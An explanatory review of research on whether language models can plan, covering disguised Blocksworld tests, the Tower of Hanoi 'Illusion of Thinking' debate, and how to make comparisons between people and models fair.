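Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version, replaces the names with unrelated words, including "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" (*AlgoPilot*, 2026). A harsher version uses random strings. Here is the four-step solution in all three versions, with made-up strings in the last column.

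| Plain | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| pick up blue | attack b | qfz b |
| stack blue on green | overcome b c | wnk b c |
| pick up red | attack a | qfz a |
| stack red on blue | overcome a b | wnk a b |

The instructions still state what each action requires and changes, which is all a careful reader needs to solve the puzzle. Conventional planning programs ignore what names mean and do equally well on every version.

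### Results from 2023 and 2024

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), from Kambhampati's group, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. A plan counted only if it worked from start to finish. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested newer models on the same kinds of problem in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The best ordinary model on plain Blocksworld was Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B. They also tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers.

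| Model | Plain | Mystery | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023, one solved example) | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B (2024, no example) | 62.6% | 0.8% | Not reported |
| o1-preview (2024, no example) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

GPT-4 solved 87% fewer problems on Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of Blocksworld, than on the original, and LLaMA solved 99% fewer. No ordinary model in the 2024 comparison solved even 5% of the disguised problems. These results fit Kambhampati's argument well, although a model could also fail because it misread the unfamiliar instructions.

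Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 what each disguised word meant. A model that could translate the problem, solve it and translate the solution back should then have done about as well as on the plain version, but GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. So it had trouble combining the steps even when it was given the meanings.

The results for o1-preview are harder to interpret. It solved over a third of the problems with random strings, where earlier models had solved almost none, but that was still 62% fewer than it solved in plain Blocksworld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar fall, from 94% to 52%, in another puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane.

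Kambhampati's group responded by treating o1 as a different kind of system, calling it an "approximate reasoner" and earlier models approximate retrievers. Since then, the original argument has applied mainly to ordinary language models, so evidence from reasoning models doesn't directly refute it. In early 2025, *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) still concluded that language models were not well suited to planning on their own.

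### How far the gap has closed

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on 360 problems and have since added models from 2026. The problems came from eight planning domains, or kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld, elevator scheduling and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The researchers generated new problems so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. In the disguised versions, they replaced every name with a random string. Each model had one attempt per problem.

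| Model | All domains, plain (of 360) | All domains, disguised | Successes lost | Blocksworld, plain (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% | 34 | 31 |
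| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% | 29 | 29 |

GPT-4.1 is an ordinary language model, and the other language models in the table are reasoning models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more plain problems than the conventional program and nearly as many disguised ones. These problems are much harder than the 2023 set, with as many as 477 blocks instead of five, so easier problems don't explain the smaller loss. Each model tried each problem only once, so differences of a few problems mean little. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems in disguise than in plain form.

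Names still affect how much working a model produces. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words and pieces of words). Two models with the same score on both versions could therefore differ a lot in how much they depend on familiar names.

Models can also sometimes recognize a puzzle despite its disguise. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's working and found that it consistently identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from the structure of the rules, but never identified the other four. Disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it didn't identify.

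This is fairly good evidence against the idea that the model succeeds only by recognising puzzles, but it relies on the model's written working. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* against assuming that such text shows how a model reaches its answer. A model could benefit from having seen a domain in training without mentioning it in its working.

One experiment suggests that an ordinary model can also cope with some renaming. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names each time.

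| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Qwen still solved 16 of the 40 problems with every name replaced, down from 27 at the start. This drop is substantial but much smaller than in the 2024 tests, and its exact size is uncertain with so few problems. The problems were small, with shortest solutions of at most ten steps, and Qwen was instructed to reason through each step before answering.

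### Three meanings of retrieval

People who say that a language model retrieves plans may mean one of three things, which Blocksworld can illustrate.

- **Copying a stored plan.** The model reproduces a solution to the same problem from its training text.
- **Filling in a learned template.** The model has learned a pattern such as "pick up X, stack X on Y, pick up Z, stack Z on X" and inserts the names from the new problem. This solves the example with three blocks, but fails if another block is sitting on X.
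- **Computing with a general procedure.** The model applies a method that works on any problem of this kind. For example, it can unstack every block onto the table and then build each tower from the bottom. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini's working often followed this method.

Players of the Tower of Hanoi can differ in a similar way, by reciting the moves, following a pattern or using the recursive rule.

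The newest results are unlikely to come from copying, since the problems were new and some of the plans had hundreds of steps. There is some evidence that earlier models used templates. *Faith and Fate* (2023) examined problems that need several steps of calculation, and found that models tended to answer correctly when the partial calculations had appeared often in their training data.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found evidence that models use general procedures to reason. They estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but for almost none of the maths questions.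 Documents that influenced the answer to one maths question tended to influence answers to others of the same type with different numbers, and many of them showed how to do the calculation. Simple maths was the only reasoning they tested, and they used only a sample of the training text, so their findings may not apply to long plans.

Kambhampati uses "retrieval" broadly. He argues that if researchers trained a model on many solved planning problems and it improved, they would only have turned planning into retrieval from memory. In the 2023 study, GPT-3 solved about 20% of the Blocksworld test problems after training on 1,000 other solved problems, compared with 1% for the original model when shown a single example. In his view, even a much better score would not show that the model could plan. But training could also teach a general procedure, and whether using one counts as planning depends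 partly on how planning is defined.

### What the disguise can tell apart

The disguise mainly tests whether a model depends on familiar words. The table shows what each method should do if the model uses it without mistakes.

| Method | Names changed, puzzle not recognised | Names changed, puzzle recognised and translated | Structure changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a stored plan | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
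| Filling in a template | Fails if the template depends on the words | Succeeds | Fails where the template doesn't fit |
| General procedure | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

If a model solves a disguised puzzle without recognising it, it can't be copying a plan written in the original words. It may be using a template based on the problem's structure or a general procedure, and its success doesn't show which. Failure doesn't show that a model lacks a good procedure, because the model may have misread the new rules or lost track of the blocks partway through. People also took much longer to solve the Tower of Hanoi when it was disguised as a puzzle about monsters and globes.

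To tell whether a model is filling in templates or following a general procedure, researchers need to change the structure of the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 110 plain Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps. It solved only 23.6%, although it had solved nearly all the small ones. They also made 100 small problems impossible to solve, and o1-preview correctly said so for only 27 of them. For another 54 it gave a full plan, as a model might if it filled in a template without checking whether the goal was possible.

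Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) changed both the description and the structure in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study of Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. They first rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract graph problem, with no mention of blocks or stacking. The model still found the shortest plans for large problems, but it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks, while on the original version it solved some problems with more than 100.

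Bohnet and colleagues then put two of the blocks needed for the goal in each tower instead of one, so that the model could no longer deal with each tower separately. It solved about 58% of the problems with either arrangement, but found the shortest plan for only 10% with the new one, compared with 21% before. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The researchers think the model has learned an efficient strategy for the simpler arrangement and falls back on a less efficient one when that doesn't fit. The 21% is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that the model's successful plans on the simpler arrangement were the shortest possible. But if the pattern holds, the model can do more than fill in a fixed template, because it still finds valid plans, though it lacks a procedure that finds the best plan for every arrangement.

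## What makes a comparison between people and language models fair?

A comparison between people and language models is fair if a difference in scores probably reflects a difference in ability rather than in the conditions of the test. People in experiments usually get instructions and practice, but researchers have often given language models neither. Language models seemed worse than people on one point of grammar, but two newer models did as well as people or better when a researcher first showed them a couple of examples. Even when the conditions match, a comparison can still be unfair if a question that reveals understanding in a person doesn't reveal it in a model.

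### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is what somebody does on a particular occasion. Someone who loses count halfway through a long sum gives the wrong answer but still knows how to add.

English speakers know how to put one clause inside another, but most get lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", an example from *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025). (The dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died.) In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone attributes such failures to limited memory and attention. He contrasts them with an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin because they have never learned it.

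Psychologists distinguish between knowledge and performance when they study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys, probably because they have poor control of their hands and not because they don't know that things fall. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tract is wrong for it. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn human language.

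Success can also mislead. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who passes a test by cheating. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that used a shortcut to identify skin cancers in photographs. It relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to have one. More generally, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that very different systems can produce the same output, so good output is only part of the evidence for an ability.

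According to Millière and Rathkopf, psychologists question both whether a person's success shows an ability and whether a failure shows the lack of one. They say researchers who study language models mostly question the successes, and accept a model's failures as evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Firestone's three proposals

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. His examples come from programs that recognise images.

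One way to make a comparison fair is to give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph that people don't notice can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. Human eyes may just be too coarse to pick up the changes, though some researchers took the mistakes as evidence that programs process images very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues tested the first explanation by adding a model of the human retina to several programs. The changes that still fooled the programs gave the cat doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

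Researchers can also make a comparison fairer by giving people the same limits as the machine. Some programs label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, which no person would do unprompted. But these programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer "some black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, people picked the program's label more often than chance would predict.

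A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and programs. One group of researchers showed them small patches cut from photographs. As the patches shrank, people's accuracy fell sharply at a certain size, while the programs' accuracy declined gradually. However, the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose new patches by testing the programs, the programs' accuracy also fell sharply.

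Some differences between people and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them did little or no better than guessing. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million examples. Firestone finds that none of his three proposals for fair comparison would explain this, and concludes that the difference is probably real for networks of that kind.

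### Nested sentences

Andrew Lampinen's study of nested sentences applies the same reasoning to language models. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Researchers can test whether a model follows this rule by stopping the sentence before a verb and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the verb's singular and plural forms. Random guessing would be right half the time.

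In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested whether four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chose the right verb forms in phrases like "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds". The models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds", when "near the cabinet" was left out, but made more when three such words were included. When a singular inner noun stood between two plural ones, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds", all four chose the wrong form more than half the time.

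*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports the human results, which came from an earlier experiment in Italian by Lakretz's group. Students read sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. They also found the inner verb of the longer sentences hard, but did better than chance. Unlike the models, they knew what they were looking for and had practised.

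Lampinen tested two versions of another language model, Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, after showing them a few example sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that, with two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger version beat people on almost every type of sentence. Both improved significantly with eight examples.

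| | Students | GPT-2 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what took the test | 61 people | 4 sizes of model | 2 sizes of model |
| Help | Instructions, 40 practice trials in each of two sessions, feedback after every trial | None | 2 or 8 example sentences |
| Inner verb in longer nested sentences | Better than chance | Worse than chance in one condition | At least as good as people |

The two examples contained less information than the students' instructions, so Lampinen did not give the models an unfair amount of help. But the comparison between GPT-2 and Chinchilla changes the model as well as adding examples. The improvement from two examples to eight is clearer evidence that examples help, because the models stayed the same.

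Lampinen's change did not address other ways the test was hard on people. Each word appeared for a quarter of a second, followed by a quarter-second gap, and students couldn't reread it. A language model can use every earlier word of the sentence when it predicts the next one. Lappin cites an argument by Oh and Linzen that this access largely explains why models now do better than people on most linguistic tasks. The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that language models can't handle nested sentences, but weak evidence that they know grammar better than people do.

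### Biases against machines

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term anthropofabulation for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, someone might dismiss a model for failing some long Tower of Hanoi problems without knowing that university students fail about four in ten of them. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner observes that critics examine machines' results closely but pay little attention to how researchers choose and score the human comparison. Millière makes a related point in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Linguists often dismiss people's grammatical errors as slips, so it is inconsistent to treat every model error as evidence of a lack of ability.

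Millière and Rathkopf describe two further biases. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of ability. They list three other possible causes of failure.

- **Extra demands in the test.** Hu and Frank (2024) asked models which of two sentences was better English, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers simply checked which sentence they gave the higher probability.
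- **Too little computation.** Some problems take more steps than a model can complete before it starts to answer. The same model may succeed if it can write out its working first.
- **Interference from another method.** Some small networks learned a general way to do a kind of addition but kept making mistakes until they lost the answers they had memorised earlier. People can make a similar mistake, as when participants in the sports experiment gave a remembered answer to a new problem.

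The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is assuming that a model lacks an ability because it doesn't solve problems the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method unlike any that people use. Only the second can add, because its method works on new sums, while the first fails on any sum missing from its table.

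*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar point about models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial" for dismissing an ability because it doesn't take a recognisably human form.

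### Testing an excuse

These arguments are risky because a defender can blame any failure on the question's wording or length, or on a lack of time. An ability that appears under no conditions is hard to tell apart from a missing one. Resource rationality faces the same objection when researchers freely choose how much weight to give the effort of thinking to fit what people did.

The answer is similar too. Someone who blames a particular limit should predict that failures will become rarer when the limit is lifted.

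| Suspected cause of failure | How researchers removed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infants' poor control of their hands | Measured where they looked | Infants seemed to know that objects fall |
| Chimpanzees' vocal tract | Taught sign language | Nim still did not learn grammar |
| A model's limited room for working | Allowed longer working | Models solved more hard maths and science problems |
| Unfamiliar words in Mystery Blocksworld | Told GPT-4 what the words meant | GPT-4 still solved only 10% |

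Geiping and colleagues (2025) showed how more computation changed a model's answer to a single question. Their model can repeat its internal calculations before it answers, without writing anything. In the question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something is too big, and the model has to say whether that is the jars or the glow sticks. It favoured the jars after a few repetitions and the glow sticks after more.

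An explanation based on a limit can also predict how failures will vary. If people struggle with nested sentences because of limited memory, each extra level should make the sentence harder, and it does. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* adds that pronouns in the innermost clause can change how hard such sentences are.

Removing a limit on a model is informative only if the model still has to supply the ability being tested. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that models were worse at completing letter patterns with a scrambled alphabet than with the normal one, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the task also requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. If they are right, a model with such a tool should do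 better. That would be a fair test of analogy but not of counting, which the tool would do. Giving a model examples raises a similar problem because they may teach it a method as well as explain the task, but practice may do the same for people.

A persistent failure doesn't conclusively prove that the ability is missing, either. Firestone accepts that another test might still reveal it, but each other explanation for the failure that researchers rule out makes this less likely.

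### When a test means something different for a model

Researchers could test people and models under the same conditions and still use a test that works only for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a few questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, it might answer those questions correctly and still not know what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages with false fronts.

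"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time both at producing an example that met certain conditions and at editing one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.) GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

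A single definition is a weak test, so Mancoridis and colleagues also looked at just the concepts that a model had both defined correctly and classified several examples of correctly. Its answers to further questions about these concepts were only modestly better than for concepts chosen by the definition alone.

They did not give people the same tasks, however. They say the tasks were not too hard for people and show examples of mistakes that somebody who understood the concept would not make. That is plausible for rhymes, but people can also fail to do something they can explain. The students who could explain more of the Tower of Hanoi strategy still failed about a quarter of their problems. The models were released in 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may have lower failure rates.

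In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted what it had been asked to produce about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 still often misapplied concepts it had defined correctly, so its mistakes may be more like a person's consistent misunderstanding.

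*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Haas and colleagues on testing moral competence. A model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints, so one sensible answer is weaker evidence of a settled view than the same answer might be from a person.

### The conditions to match

Firestone's proposals suggest that researchers should make test conditions equal for people and models where they can, and adapt them to each where they can't. These conditions can all affect scores, on planning puzzles as well as other tests.

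| Condition | How it can differ | A fairer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Students know what to look for, but a model gets only the sentences | Describe the task and what counts as success to both |
| Practice | Students practise with feedback, but a model sees no examples | Give both a similar number of worked examples |
| Attempts | One side has a single try, and the other counts its best of several | Allow the same number of tries and score them the same way |
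| Time | A person has seconds per move, and a model has a limit on its working | Try several limits for each and report how scores change |
| Notes | A person works in their head, but a model writes out its working | Allow notes for both or for neither |
| Visible state | A person can see the pieces, but a model has to keep track of them | Show both the current position after each step |
| Incentives | A person works for money or course credit | Tell both what earns points, and check that people are trying |

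It is hard to give people and language models equal time because seconds of thought cannot be converted into words of written working. Varying the limit for both at least shows whether either was short of time.

Incentives have no obvious equivalent for a language model. Firestone notes that psychologists comparing species use whatever reward each group will work for, such as water for rodents, stickers for children and money for adults. For a model, the nearest substitute may be a clear statement of the goal, such as using as few moves as possible.

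## Do people and language models fail on the same puzzles?

People and language models both do worse as puzzles get longer, but researchers have seldom tested them on the same ones. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, people easily beat the language models of 2022, but by 2024 the best model scored higher than those people had. On the Tower of Hanoi, models from 2025 solved five disks nearly every time and began to fail at seven or eight. Researchers have very little data on how people do with that many disks, so it is unclear whether they would fail too.

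### Fifty people and some blocks

Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, picked at random from the set they had used to test models. Everyone read the same rules as the models and practised on an example. They then wrote a plan for the real problem and translated it into actions chosen from a list of allowed ones. People earned a bonus if their plan was valid.

| | Valid plan | Shortest possible plan |
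|---|---|---|
| People | 39 of 50 (78%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| GPT-3 | 6 of 600 (1%) | 2 of 600 (0.3%) |
| InstructGPT | 41 of 600 (7%) | 35 of 600 (6%) |
| BLOOM | 4 of 250 (2%) | 3 of 150 (2%) |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT were OpenAI models, and BLOOM was an openly available one. The models' figures for shortest plans come from a separate test that asked for the shortest plan. People were not asked for the shortest plan, but 35 of their 39 valid plans were as short as possible.

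In a second experiment, 17 of 23 people (74%) solved a problem unaided. Another 22 people saw a plan that InstructGPT had written, and 18 of them (82%) solved the problem. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Only four of the 22 thought the suggested plan was correct.

With 50 people, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. Each person solved one problem, so the results don't show how quickly people's performance falls as problems get longer. The problems were small, and most needed no more than eight steps.

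Like the models, people had no blocks to move and had to write out the whole plan, so the conditions were unusually similar. The models are long out of date, and o1-preview later solved nearly all problems of the same kind. The 50 people saw only plain Blocksworld, so there is no human score to compare with the models' low scores on Mystery Blocksworld.

### The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi with more and more disks. The instructions gave the rules and, as an example, the seven-move solution for three disks. The model had to write the complete list of moves in one reply, and a program checked them. An answer counted as correct if every move was legal and the tower reached the third peg, however many moves it took. Each model made 25 attempts at each number of disks.

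Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy on larger towers dropped to nearly zero. The models wrote longer reasoning as the towers grew, but they began to write less near the point of failure, although most were far below their length limit.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the instructions, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers think this shows a weakness in following logical steps, since finding a solution should take much more work than executing one.

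People also have trouble carrying out a strategy they know, as the students taught in Welsh's laboratory did. But those students did better than an untaught group, whereas the algorithm gave the models no clear benefit.

### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, attributes models' failures to the length of the answers. In another person's replication, a model stopped partway "to avoid making this too long". A program that checks only the list of moves would score this as a failure to solve the puzzle.

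Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. A solution for 12 disks would then take 40,950 tokens and one for 13 disks 81,910, so only the 12-disk solution fits within a limit of 64,000. A solution for eight disks would take just 2,550. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests they stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

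In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks. They also replied that the models made mistakes early: with eight disks, the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, it usually came within the first 100 of 1,023. Running out of output space can't explain an illegal move so near the start.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of failure. They tested six models and used other language models to search the written working for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. The last column of the table shows how many of each model's failures they attributed to this.

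| Model | 5 disks | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks | Failures blamed on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98% | 74% | 41% | 8% | 0% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% | 55% | 16% | 2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 60% | 29% | 5% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 52% | 22% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 96% | 66% | 34% | 7% | 0% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 83% | 61% | 22% | 4% | 20% |

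Lawsen's explanation therefore fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two of the main models in the Apple study by Shojaee and colleagues, much better than it fits the other four models. Most of those four models' failures were plain mistakes.

The figures are approximate. The paper describes 30 problems per size, but one mistake in 30 gives 97%, so scores of 98% and 99% must be based on a different count. The method for detecting complaints about length is also rough. It missed about 20% of the cases that human judges identified and wrongly flagged about 21% of the others. The paper says that every solution fits within the models' limits, but it also estimates that Claude models use about 25 tokens per move. At that rate, eight disks would take about 6,400 tokens, but twelve would take about 102,000, well over the 64,000 allowed, so the Claude scores for twelve disks are uninformative.

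Training a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, not to stop early helped it only a little, so stopping early seems to have caused only a few of its failures. Igbinedion and colleagues trained it on successful solutions whose working contained no complaints about length. On seven disks, the rate of such complaints fell by almost half, but the number of problems solved rose only from one in 30 to two. On five disks, it rose from 23 to 25.

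### Small errors add up

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail on long solutions, because one illegal move spoils the whole attempt. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) point out in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that if a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets m moves in a row right with probability pᵐ.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
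|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A sharp drop in accuracy therefore doesn't have to mean that the model stops understanding the puzzle. For medium-sized towers, the scores of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fit a constant error rate per move fairly well. They imply about one failure for every 500 to 700 moves at seven, eight and ten disks, but about one for every 3,000 at five disks. Something else must make small towers easier, perhaps that their solutions appear more often in the training text.

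*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea more directly by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and varying how many of the solution's first moves the models had to write. The instructions gave a simple rule for which disk to move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, is the number of the disk. For example, move 6 is 110 in binary, so the player moves disk 2. Accuracy still fell as the list of moves got longer, in the pattern that small random errors would produce.

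People's mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi cluster just after a large disk has reached its goal. In the shortest eight-disk solution, disk 6 first moves on move 32 and disk 7 on move 64. If models lose track of goals as people do, their errors should cluster after moves like these. An average first error around move 40 doesn't show whether they cluster there.

### One move at a time

People usually have the disks in front of them, while the models in these tests had to keep track of the position themselves. Two research groups made the models' task more like the human one.

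In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached, which kept every reply short. Over ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, the model still began to struggle at around eight. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they began to have trouble at four disks and often moved back and forth without making progress.

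*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the human conditions. The models moved one disk at a time, saw the new position after each move and had a record of all earlier moves. The program blocked illegal moves. But the models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions, and with eight disks they repeated the same next moves about 40% of the time.

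People also get into loops, as they did early in the monster puzzles. But the players Ruiz and Newell studied never moved the same disk twice in a row, which rules out the simplest loops. Su and colleagues ran each test once, on two ordinary models that did not write out long reasoning. Reasoning models might have avoided the loops.

Here is how the conditions compare with those of Welsh and Huizinga's experiment with students.

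| | Students | Shojaee and colleagues | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tower | 4 disks | 12 disks | 10 disks | 8 disks |
| Moves per turn | One | All | A few | One |
| Current position | Always in view | Shown only at the start | Shown at each request | Shown after each move |
| Attempts | One per problem | 25 per size | 10 per size | One per size |
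| Result | 36% to 42% failed at 11 to 15 moves | Trouble from 7 or 8 disks | Trouble from about 8 disks | Trouble at fewer disks than with one long reply |

Some differences remain even when the model can see each new position. The students had to use the fewest possible moves, while Shojaee and colleagues accepted any legal solution. People do much better when any legal solution counts, as they did on the Tower of London.

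The starting and target positions also differ. Half of the students' problems ended with the disks spread over the pegs. The models had to move a complete tower, the standard puzzle, whose solution is easy to find on the web. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by starting from random positions and changing the labels on the pegs.

### Size and difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues also tested river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves, although it could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training text contains fewer examples of river crossings.

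Lawsen noticed that some of these puzzles can't be solved. A boat for three people can carry at most five pairs across, and the experiment included puzzles with six or more. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, but pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle even with 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. As with people on the disguised towers, the puzzle's size predicted its difficulty poorly.

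Khan and colleagues also found that o4-mini, without tools, repeatedly declared some solvable puzzles impossible. When it could write and run programs, it solved one with 20 pairs. Its first method was wrong, but it discovered this by running a simulation and switched to another. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, also wrote a program but kept to its faulty method. Khan and colleagues compare this persistence to the set effect that Luchins demonstrated with water jars. They report just a few conversations with each model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

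### Programs and votes

Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but the program takes only a few lines and is the same for any number of disks. Writing it shows that a model knows the recursive rule or remembers a well-known program, but not that it can follow the rule for hundreds of moves.

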